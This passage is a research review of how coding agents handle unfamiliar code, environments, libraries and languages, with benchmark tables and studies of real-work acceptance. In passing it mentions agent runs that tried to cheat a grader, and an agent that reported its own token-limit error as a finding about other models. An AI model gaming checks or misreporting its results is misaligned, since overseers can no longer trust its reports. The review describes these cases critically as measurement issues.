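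Li and colleagues made changes that gave the models much more work. They routed imports through a chain of four extra files, put look-alike files next to the one that needed repair and moved constants into separate data files. On SWE-bench Verified, the average pass rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from about 5 to 13. The changes removed familiar shortcuts. Before them, GPT-5 opened only one file in more than half of the tasks it solved. But a person new to the project would also need longer to follow a chain of four files, so lost familiarity can't explain the whole 17-point fall.

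### Breaking an assumption about the environment

Singh and colleagues tested environmental novelty by changing a task's environment so that an unstated assumption behind the usual method no longer held, for example that a command behaves in the usual way. The instruction and the grader (the scripts that check the result) stayed the same, and nobody told the agent about the change. The adaptation gap is

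adaptation gap = pass rate on the original tasks − pass rate on the changed tasks

In one example, an agent has to start a background server, train a small statistical model and register it. Agents normally start the server with the standard command `nohup`. In the changed environment, `nohup` fails to launch the server, but starting it directly still works. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, started the server without `nohup` and finished the task. In another, it kept trying commands that used `nohup` and never got the server to work.

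Singh and colleagues produced these pairs of tasks with an automated process called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). GPT-5.5 first attempted each original task eight times, and AGNI kept the tasks that GPT-5.5 solved at least once. A model then analyzed the runs and listed the assumptions behind them, which could be about what the agent would find, which tools it could use, what it was allowed to do or how the system would respond to its actions. AGNI proposed changes that would break one of these assumptions, built the changed environment and wrote a solution adapted to it.

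A changed task was kept only if the adapted solution worked and the original solution failed. GPT-5.5 also had to solve the changed task at least once in eight new runs, and every successful run had to show that the model had dealt with the change. A task was rejected if any run included an attempt to cheat the grader.

The final collection has 345 pairs from three sets of command-line tasks, with 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted each task five times with the same scaffold and a limit of 32 turns.

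| Model | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed | Gap in points | Gap on Endless Terminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 79.7% | 9.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.9% | 46.6% | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 73.8% | 61.4% | 12.4 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.0% | 54.0% | 12.0 | 15.1 |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.0% | 16.6% | 23.4 | 36.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.0% | 13.3% | 14.7 | 49.2 |
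| Mistral-Large-3 | 21.1% | 6.9% | 14.3 | 40.9 |
| Average | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 | 30.7 |

On TB-Lite, the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6%. Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three sets.

A gap in points can understate the loss for weak models, because their original scores are low. Mistral-Large-3 dropped 14.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2, which was two thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth of its successes. Models that did well on the original tasks mostly did well on the changed ones too, as Miller and colleagues found for image recognition. But the match is far from exact. For example, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than DeepSeek on the original Terminal-Bench 2 tasks and lower on the changed ones.

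### What the adaptation gap leaves out

Most changes to an environment don't matter for a given task. Making a folder read-only, for example, doesn't affect an agent that never writes to it. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that defeated the original solution, so the gap measures how much agents lose when their usual method fails. Estimating the loss in ordinary work also requires knowing how often that happens. If one real task in twenty contained such a change, the average gap of 16.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2 would mean a loss of about 0.8 points (16.5 ÷ 20) over all tasks.

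The requirement that GPT-5.5 solve each changed task at least once has the opposite effect. It removes the changes that GPT-5.5 could not handle, which would have made the gap larger. It also favours GPT-5.5 in comparisons with other models, because a task could stay in even if they never solved it. But the changes target assumptions that GPT-5.5 made, so a model that approached the tasks differently might have avoided them, though this rarely happened. Models used the changed part of the environment in more than 90% of their runs, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it.

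Singh and colleagues also selected the final pairs to cover small, medium and large losses. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it means the average gap partly reflects the mixture they chose. A language model rated how plausibly each change could occur in practice, and 72% of the changes received a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Singh and colleagues used these ratings to help balance the collection, but not to exclude unlikely changes.

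Part of the gap also comes from the extra work the change creates. Even an agent that knows a folder is read-only has to make it writable or find another way. On Endless Terminals, telling agents about the change in advance recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. Roughly 22 points of the average 31-point gap therefore came from not knowing about the change, and the other 9 from difficulty in dealing with it.

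People would also do worse if nobody told them about the change. No people attempted the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether agents are worse than people at recovering from an assumption that no longer holds.

### Noticing a change and responding to it

Agents often recognised that something was wrong and still failed. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on the changed Endless Terminals tasks. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something unexpected had happened in about 80% of their runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of its runs and found a method that worked in 77.5%. The figures for Grok were 55.3% and 47.1%. Grok repeated a method that had already failed in 41% of its runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. These differences are large, but small differences between models mean little because GPT-5.5 labelled its own runs as well as its competitors'.

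Identifying the cause of an obstacle seems to help. Mistral-Large-3 solved 57% of the tasks when it identified the cause and then changed its method, but only 16% when it found a way around the obstacle without identifying the cause. The diagnosis may not account for the whole difference, because the runs without one may have involved harder tasks.

More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of changed Endless Terminals tasks it solved from 41.5% to 61.9% and narrowed its gap from 44 to 33 points. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high effort.

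The training experiments are the most direct evidence on familiarity, because the researchers controlled which tasks were used to train the model. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on either 8,000 unaltered tasks or 8,000 tasks, half of which had changed environments. None of the training tasks appeared in the test.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points |
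|---|---|---|---|
| None of this practice | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| 8,000 original tasks, none changed | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| 4,000 original tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| 4,000 original tasks and changed versions of the same 4,000 | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |

Training on unaltered tasks raised the model's score on the original tasks by 21 points but its score on the changed ones by only 4. When the training included changed environments, the model scored about the same on the original tasks and more than twice as high on the changed ones, probably because it had become familiar with this style of change. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source, the same training raised the score on changed tasks only from 2.7% to at most 5.0%.

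### Accuracy and effort

Both main experiments tested GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes when the code was disguised, and DeepSeek lost 8%. When the environment was changed on Terminal-Bench 2, they lost 39% and 18%, respectively. DeepSeek lost a smaller share both times, although GPT-5.4-mini scored higher on the original Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the agreement between the experiments suggests that coping with novelty is partly a separate skill, which scores on familiar tasks don't measure well.

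The experiments differ more in how many steps the agents took than in how accurate they were. Disguised code raised the average number of actions by 62% to 116%. In the changed environments, the models that adapted best took only 1.4 to 2.2 extra turns on average, and the weakest took less than one. This is probably because unfamiliar names are visible from the first file listing, so the agent has to search before it can do anything else. A changed environment looks normal until the usual method fails, sometimes without an error message.

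In one such task, the agent had to count the errors, warnings and information messages in a set of log files. The changed environment stored the logs in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search returned no matches and no error. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the result as suspect, inspected the raw bytes and counted correctly. In a run of GPT-5.5, the stronger model, the agent also treated the zeros as suspect, but it repeated the same kind of search and then submitted a summary with zero for every category.

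## Unfamiliar libraries, languages and subject areas

With the disguised version of Django, researchers can compare only two levels of familiarity. If distance from the training data causes errors, the error rate should also rise gradually as material becomes rarer. Several studies test this with material ranging from famous libraries to code written after the models' training data ended.

### Calls to half-known functions

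*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 622 short Python tasks, each needing one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. The prompt includes the set-up code and a comment about what the next line should do, and stops just before the call. In one task, the comment asks for stored files, which Microsoft calls blobs, to be marked for deletion, and the right call is `delete_blobs`.

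A model that has read a lot of code for this service will have seen that call many times, but one that has read only a little may know the word "blobs" and that such functions usually start with "delete" or "remove". It could easily write `remove_blobs`, which looks just as plausible but doesn't exist.

Jain and colleagues counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They considered a call valid if it named the right function and its arguments matched the official documentation.

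| Model | More than 100 appearances | 11 to 100 | 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.4% | 37.3% | 11.6% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |

All 12 models in the study did worse at each step from common to rare functions. GPT-4o got 61% of calls to the rarest functions wrong, even though it solved 90% of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises. Rare functions may also be more complicated, which could explain some of the errors. Jain and colleagues chose varied functions for each group to limit this effect, but that doesn't rule it out.

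These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the differences between the models are still informative. GPT-4o beat the smallest StarCoder2 model by 9 points on common functions and by 27 points on rare ones, so better models gained more where there was less training data. Outside coding, Kandpal and colleagues found a similar rise in accuracy on trivia questions as the number of relevant documents increased.

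### Invented packages

Models also invent whole packages, the bundles of code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked the recommended packages against the registries. On average, 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% from open models did not exist.

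Models often invented the same package name repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Asking a model the same question again is therefore a poor test of whether a package is real.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. The prompts come from two sources, each with one set about topics popular before 2023 and another about topics popular during 2023.

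| Source of the prompts | Topics from before 2023 | Topics from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the programmers' site Stack Overflow | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Tasks that a model wrote from package descriptions | 4.8% | 5.4% |

The original 16 models also invented more packages for the 2023 topics. For some of those models, 2023 was close to the end of their training data or after it, which could explain the difference. It can't explain why Churilov's five models, which came out in October 2025 or later, all did worse on the 2023 topics in both sets of prompts. The most likely reason is that people had written less about the newer topics, although the topics may differ in other ways. The effect is much smaller than the one for cloud functions.

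The count of invented packages depends heavily on how researchers check the names. For example, Python programs import the PyYAML package as `yaml`. Churilov's earlier versions counted such correct imports as inventions, and fixing this and some smaller faults lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a larger effect from counting modules that come with Python as invented, which would have raised the average Python rate across eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%.

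All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. More than half of these differ by a single character from a real package, and a few apply a naming convention where it doesn't hold. For instance, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service` that look like separate packages, but they come only as part of the main Ember package. Churilov suggests that the models learned these mistakes from the same public text. If so, a second model from another company is not an independent check on the first.

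The 2024 models invented more packages in JavaScript than in Python, while the 2026 models did the reverse. Both languages are very common in public code, so familiarity with the language doesn't fully explain the errors. Churilov thinks the newer models have learned npm's naming habits better than Python's more varied ones. Most of the research covers only these two languages, as *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) points out, so it provides little evidence about package names in languages with less public code.

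An invented package usually causes an immediate error because the installation fails, unless somebody has registered the name, possibly to spread malware. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 had been registered within about six months, at least one with malware. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) covers such cases by counting a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's knowledge cut-off. This definition makes sense for a model that answers from memory, but an agent with web access might have found a new package legitimately.

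### A call that stops working

A model can also know a function very well and still get it wrong, because the library has changed. For years, programmers who used the Python library pandas added rows to a table like this:

`table = table.append(new_rows, ignore_index=True)`

Version 1.4 began to warn that this method would disappear, and version 2.0 removed it in 2023. The same line now stops the program with a message that the table has no attribute `append`. The replacement is:

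`table = pd.concat([table, new_rows], ignore_index=True)`

Familiarity makes this mistake more likely, because thousands of old tutorials and forum answers use `append`. But an agent that runs its code will see the error message and can usually fix the line in a step or two, so the outdated knowledge adds some work without making the result less accurate.

A changed default is more dangerous than a change that makes code fail, because the agent sees no error message. In scikit-learn, a random forest, which makes predictions by combining many decision trees, had 10 trees by default before version 0.22 and has had 100 since. A program that doesn't set the number runs in both versions but gives different results. If an agent uses a newer version but remembers the old default and reports that it used 10 trees, the report is wrong, and running the code again will not reveal the mistake.

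Invented options can also go unnoticed. Many JavaScript functions accept a set of options and ignore any they don't recognise. If an agent passes an invented `retries` option to one of these functions, the program works normally until a connection fails and isn't retried.

### The same problems in obscure languages

Programming languages allow a cleaner comparison than libraries, because researchers can set the same problems in each language. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems, from adding two integers to counting prime numbers, and tested five models on them in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which people invented as curiosities and hardly anyone uses for real work. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark, which move along a row of numbers and change them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning.

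For each problem in an esoteric language, the models received the language's documentation. Some runs also included solved examples or up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter, the program that runs the code. The table gives the best score any model achieved with any of these methods.

| Language | Repositories tagged on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
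| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Models score far lower in the five obscure languages than in Python, and none solved any problem beyond the 20 easiest in any of the five. Among these languages, however, scores don't follow the amount of public code. Befunge-98 has the best score, although it has fewer repositories than Brainfuck or Whitespace.

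Sharma and Chopra find that the types of error varied by language. When GPT-5.4 worked without examples or feedback, most of its programs in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare broke the rules of the language and never ran. Far more of its Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs ran but gave the wrong output. Sharma and Chopra attribute this to the first three languages being scarcer, even though Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98. The design of the languages explains the pattern at least as well. Any text with matching brackets is a valid Brainfuck program, whereas a single visible character made a Whitespace program invalid in this test.

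It is also hard to tell how much of the drop comes from scarce training data and how much from languages that are awkward for anyone. Sharma and Chopra argue that scarcity matters most. They point out that AI systems have done well on olympiad problems and open questions in mathematics, and that models remain accurate in less common but practical languages such as Rust. But the Python scores already show that the problems are easy, and success in Rust doesn't establish how well a model would write Brainfuck if it had seen as much Brainfuck as Python. Sharma and Chopra accept that a proper test would need to vary the amount of training on an invented language while keeping its complexity fixed.

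One of the two wrote reference solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the documentation and an interpreter. A person can therefore do these tasks, but the paper doesn't report how long the solutions took to write.

### What changes when the agent can run the code

A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), gave agents the same problems in four of the languages. Each agent could edit files, run its programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. Two of the models appear in both papers.

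| Language | GPT-5.4, best earlier score | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, best earlier score | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting both times, went from solving almost nothing to solving almost everything without any further training on these languages. Scarce training data made it fail when it had little chance to experiment, but did not limit what it could eventually do. Kimi K2.5 improved much less. The two models are only 1.4 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, so this difference would have been hard to predict from their scores on familiar code.

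The strongest agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. On the problem of adding two integers, Opus first submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Python lets an agent name each stored number and reuse working code, whereas in raw Brainfuck the agent has to keep track of every position itself, and a small edit can break the rest of the program.

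When Sharma and colleagues forbade generators, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python. The agents had thus used generators to turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, as an agent could do with the cipher by writing a few lines of Python. The large drop also suggests that much of the difficulty of Brainfuck is bookkeeping, which would be hard for people too.

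Telling weaker agents about this method helped them little or not at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice to build a generator. When it also received a small library of working helper code, which contained no solutions, it solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved no more than 7 either way. A company with an in-house language may therefore help an agent more by providing tested helper code than by writing a longer manual, provided the agent is strong enough to use the code.

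### Codebases newer than the models

New and private libraries are more common in real work than obscure languages. Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced UnseenCodeBench in *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs*. The benchmark has 252 tasks on three C++ projects and one Python project. Each task is to write code that combines several of the project's own functions, and tests check whether the code works.

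Ou and colleagues chose projects created on GitHub after 1 March 2025 to make sure that the models had not seen the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro have training cut-offs in January 2025, and GPT-5.1's is earlier. Two other models have no published cut-off, so the researchers had to infer it. The creation date is a fairly good check, though parts of a project can be older than its repository.

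Ou and colleagues also treat the models' low scores as evidence that the code was not in the training data. The scores could be low because the tasks are hard, and it would be circular to also use them as evidence of how unseen code affects a model.

Without any help, the five models solved between 5.9% and 9.1% of the tasks on average. These scores are a poor measure of skill, because the models saw neither the code nor its documentation, and even an excellent engineer would have had to guess the function names. The scores with retrieval, where a search added similar pieces of the project's code to the prompt, are more informative. They ranged from 11.0% to 21.4%.

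Even then, the best model failed on almost four tasks in five. But the search may have missed relevant code, and the models could not open other files or run what they had written. An agent can do both, so it probably fails on new code much less often than these models did.

### When documentation helps and when it hurts

Jain and colleagues measured how far documentation offsets the loss on cloud functions. When the smallest StarCoder2 model received the name and arguments of the right function, its share of valid calls rose from 41.8% to 86.8%. The full documentation, about 13 times as long, raised the share slightly more, to 88.8%. A general description of the function without its arguments raised it to only 53.2%.

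In practice, a search doesn't always find the right page. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a search that found it only half the time.

| GPT-4o's valid calls | Common functions | Less common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| Documentation every time | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% |
| Documentation only when needed | 94.2% | 82.0% | 55.4% |

Always supplying documentation helped GPT-4o with rare functions but greatly hurt its performance on common ones, because an irrelevant page often led it away from a call it already knew. The selective method let the model try first, then looked up the documentation only if the function in this attempt did not exist or the model had given any part of the function's name a probability below 80%. It looked up documentation for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones, so lookups closely matched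 unfamiliarity even though no one told the model which functions were rare.

Jain and colleagues also tried the existence check alone with the smallest StarCoder2 model. It kept the score on common functions from falling, but the score on rare ones was 36.0%, compared with 46.1% when the model always received documentation. Some wrong calls used a function that exists but does something else, or used the right function with the wrong arguments, and checking names against a list can't catch either mistake. Newer models may be less easily misled by an irrelevant page, and an agent can search again when a page doesn't fit.

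In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, retrieval also cut the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Some other defences, which change how a model chooses its next word, raised the rate to as much as 32.3%.

### Training on the codebase

Ou and colleagues also trained small models on the new projects. The best one, with 14 billion parameters, solved 38.5% of the UnseenCodeBench tasks, compared with 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with retrieval. Most of the benefit came from exercises in using the code, which the researchers generated partly from each project's own tests. A version trained on the source code without these exercises solved only 0.5% of the tasks on the largest project, so a model can be trained on an entire codebase and still be unable to use it. However, the exercises and the benchmark both combine functions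 from the same projects, so the test tasks were similar to the ones used in training.

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap way to train a coding agent for one repository. A stronger teacher model starts from a randomly chosen function and makes a change to the code. It then writes a description of the change and tries to reproduce it from the description alone. A smaller model is trained on records of this work. The smaller model matched its teacher on Django tasks after training on about 8,000 records from Django, at a cost of $1,300, but it did not when trained on twice as many records from other projects.

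They present the method as a way to adapt agents to private code, but Django is public, and both models had probably seen much of its code already. The result shows that practice on one repository can help even when the code is familiar. The gain on private code could be larger or smaller.

Greater familiarity can also change which errors remain. In UnseenCodeBench, a C++ program that calls a nonexistent function fails to compile, so the mistake is obvious at once. The table shows the share of answers that compiled but failed the tests.

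| Project | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with retrieval | Small model trained on the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| sqlgen | 0.8% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| reaction | 3.3% | 9.4% | 12.9% |
| Hexi | 2.0% | 4.8% | 7.0% |

The share rose at each step in all three projects, although the number of correct answers rose by more in nearly every case. The last column comes from a different model, so the comparison is rough. But it makes sense that a model with no knowledge of a library writes code that hardly ever compiles, while one with partial knowledge more often writes code that runs but is wrong. Python gives even less warning, because it doesn't check for invented functions before the program starts. If an agent calls one in code that handles a rare error, the program can run for months before it reaches that line.

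## What records of real work show

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose the tasks and the agent had to attempt all of them. At work, people decide which tasks to give an agent and then judge whether its answers are good enough. If unfamiliar material causes errors, records of real work should contain more failures on rarer material, but these two decisions can hide the difference.

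### Pull requests by agents on GitHub

Much of the public evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests by people and by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) follows earlier work in counting merged pull requests as accepted and those closed without merging as rejected. It uses only repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars, a common measure of popularity.

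*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) uses a 500-star cutoff for repositories. The projects had merged 6,774 (61%) of the 11,048 closed agent pull requests in those repositories. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), earlier studies found that popular repositories accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, and that projects merge developers' Claude Code pull requests less often than the same developers' other pull requests.

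Acceptance also varies with the kind of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 84.0% for chores (routine maintenance), 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance improvements. Models have probably seen more examples of routine work, so familiarity could help explain the difference. But routine work is also easier, and the paper notes that projects may review documentation less strictly.

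The evidence from mobile apps is mixed. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that Android projects accepted all of the agents' translation changes, 88% of user interface changes and 75% of bug fixes, with lower rates for features and restructuring. In iOS projects, acceptance rates hardly varied by type of task. If models did better on routine changes because their training data contained more of them, we would expect a similar pattern on both platforms, unless there were too few iOS pull requests to show it.

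None of these breakdowns measures novelty or compares programming languages directly. Stars are a rough guide to novelty, since a popular project's code is more likely to appear in training data, but a minimum of 100 or 500 stars excludes the obscure projects where a loss from novelty would be easiest to see. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on how researchers select and count pull requests. Copilot's overall rate is 68.0% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* and 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026).

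*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by agents, comes closest to measuring familiarity. It counts how many of the agent's pull requests the repository had already merged.

| The repository's history with the agent | Fixes accepted |
|---|---|
| No earlier pull requests from it | 37% |
| Earlier pull requests, none merged | 31% |
| 1 to 4 merged | 51% |
| 5 to 19 merged | 58% |
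| 20 or more merged | 70% |

This mostly measures how familiar the project is with the agent. Merging a pull request does not retrain the model, so a project's twentieth task is no closer to the model's training data than its first, unless the developer has released a new version between them. Maintainers may have learned which tasks to hand over or come to trust the agent, and those who got poor results may have stopped using it. Some of the repositories with the lowest acceptance rates don't accept pull requests from agents.

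The model's familiarity with a repository could still explain part of a long record of merged work. If an agent does well there because the code was in its training data, the maintainers will merge its early work and give it more. We can't tell from the acceptance rates how large this effect is.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure of error

A rejected pull request may contain good code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes a manual study of rejected agent pull requests, which found that most failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the build or tests failed. Only the build and test failures clearly point to a mistake by the agent. In another study the paper describes, the main problem was faults in how the code worked, but that study looked at rejected pull requests that reviewers had examined and commented on.

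Merged code can also be wrong. METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, and a busier reviewer might have merged many of them. About one in nine of the 11,048 pull requests in the 500-star repositories had no comment from a person. The acceptance rates also ignore what happens after the merge, so a change still counts as a success if someone finds a bug in it a month later or the project reverts it.

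Suppose an agent writes correct code for 70% of tasks in a familiar framework and 50% in an unfamiliar one. In the familiar framework, reviewers know what to look for and merge 95% of the correct changes and 10% of the wrong ones, so they accept about 70% of all changes. In the unfamiliar one, they merge 95% of the correct changes and 60% of the wrong ones, so they accept about 78%. The agent's acceptance rate is therefore higher in the framework where it makes more errors.

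The choice of tasks can also hide the effect of novelty. For example, a team's agent might be able to solve 80% of all tasks in a familiar repository and 50% in an unfamiliar one. If the team gives it every familiar task but only the easiest fifth of the unfamiliar ones, and it solves 80% of those, the logged success rates for the two repositories would be the same. Selection can exaggerate the effect too, for example if people use the agent in unfamiliar code only after they have failed at a task themselves.

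### Whole features in a company's repositories

Testing agents on a fixed set of tasks from real work, and judging every answer by the same standard, avoids the problem of uneven reviewing. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents PACE-Bench, a set of 43 such tasks built from development records at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group. Each task began as a conversation between a developer and a coding agent that ended in accepted code. The tested agents received the repository and one requirements document, which combined the original request with any later clarifications. The accepted changes are large, with a median of 1,465 lines across 15 files.

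Experts checked 750 acceptance points, or about 17 per task. A language model then classified each point as fully, partly or not covered by an agent's code, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers 95.2% of the time. Partial coverage earns half credit, and more important points count for more. A task counts as completely delivered if it scores at least 95 out of 100 and every point is at least partly covered.

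The eight main models, all using the same scaffold, averaged between 52.1 and 78.1. GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest and completely delivered 6 of the 43 tasks (14.0%). The code that the company originally accepted averaged 98.35, so the standard is achievable.

Even without novelty, we would expect agents to complete few tasks with so many requirements in full. If an agent had a 78% chance of meeting each of 17 independent requirements, it would meet all of them in only about 1.5% of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol fully completed nearly ten times that share, so the requirements it missed must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

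Those tasks probably left more of their requirements unstated. The eight models averaged 75.0 on tasks where fewer than a quarter of the acceptance points had to be inferred from the document, and 56.8 where more than half did. All eight tended to score lower when more had to be inferred. But after Liu and colleagues adjusted for having tested twelve possible explanations, the link was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.076).

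The score had almost no relation to the length of the requirements document or to the number of changed lines or files. With 43 tasks, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Nearly all of these tasks are also large, so agents might still do much better on a ten-line repair in the same repositories.

It is harder to say how much of the shortfall comes from unfamiliar code, because all the tasks come from the company's internal records and there is no matching set from public projects, whereas SWE-Bench Pro's private set has a public counterpart. Liu and colleagues did test whether knowledge of the code would help, by giving Qwen3.7-Max different kinds of prepared material on 28 tasks and comparing the scores with those it got without any.

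| Material supplied | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | |
| File paths and names of classes and methods | 57.8 | −0.7 |
| Descriptions of the relevant code | 59.2 | +0.7 |
| General documentation of the company's systems | 57.0 | −1.5 |

If the main obstacle had been a lack of knowledge about the code, the descriptions should have helped more. However, the test covers only one model, and written material may be the wrong way to fix that problem. In the Brainfuck experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from written advice but improved a great deal when it was given working helper code.

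The kinds of mistakes agents made suggest that unfamiliar code played some part. Unfinished code and missing connections accounted for 72.0% of the lost credit. For example, an agent might write a function to handle a new type of request but never register it with the application, so nothing calls it. An agent that has learned Django has learned where to register a new page, but in a company's own framework it has to find the right file first. According to their logs, agents that missed a requirement had often never opened a file they needed.

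Inadequate checking accompanied missed requirements even more often, and it would cause errors in familiar code too. GPT-5.6-Sol ran a successful check after its last edit in only 5 of the 43 tasks. With OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, it did so in 16, but it still completed 14.0% of the tasks.

Unstated requirements are therefore the best-supported explanation, and document length is the least supported. Unfamiliar code falls in between, and it overlaps with the first explanation because someone who knows the company's shopping apps well could infer many of the unstated requirements.

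The company's usage records also suggest that acceptance rates can be a poor measure of an agent's ability. Between February and August, the median rate at which developers adopted the agent's code rose from 65% to 86%. Over three releases of the scaffold with the same model, the average score on the 43 fixed tasks rose by only 3.7 points, and each release completed just one task. Newer models may explain some of the rise in adoption, but developers may also have learned which tasks to give the agent.

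### Research and design at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, which includes much more than code. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks that covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get, and made one attempt without help.

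*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

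The choice of tasks probably lowered the October scores, as it did in ExpertCrowd-SWE. Before publishing the scores, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

Novelty could explain why agents reuse existing ideas. A research plan should contain something nobody has tried, and a model trained to predict text may fall back on proposals that are common in its training data, much as GPT-4 fell back on common words when decoding ciphers. But people also reuse ideas when they don't know how to improve on them or don't spend long enough on the problem. Relying on a first attempt looks more like a lack of effort or self-criticism, which could cause errors in familiar work just as easily.

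Other failures had little to do with unfamiliar material. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Testing language models is a familiar subject, and the agent had all the information it needed to notice its mistake.

The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that require judgement. Familiarity with the kind of task may partly explain this, because developers can more easily give models practice on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Judgement may also be hard to learn however much practice a model gets. Epoch did not rate how close each task was to the training data, so the scores are consistent with both explanations.

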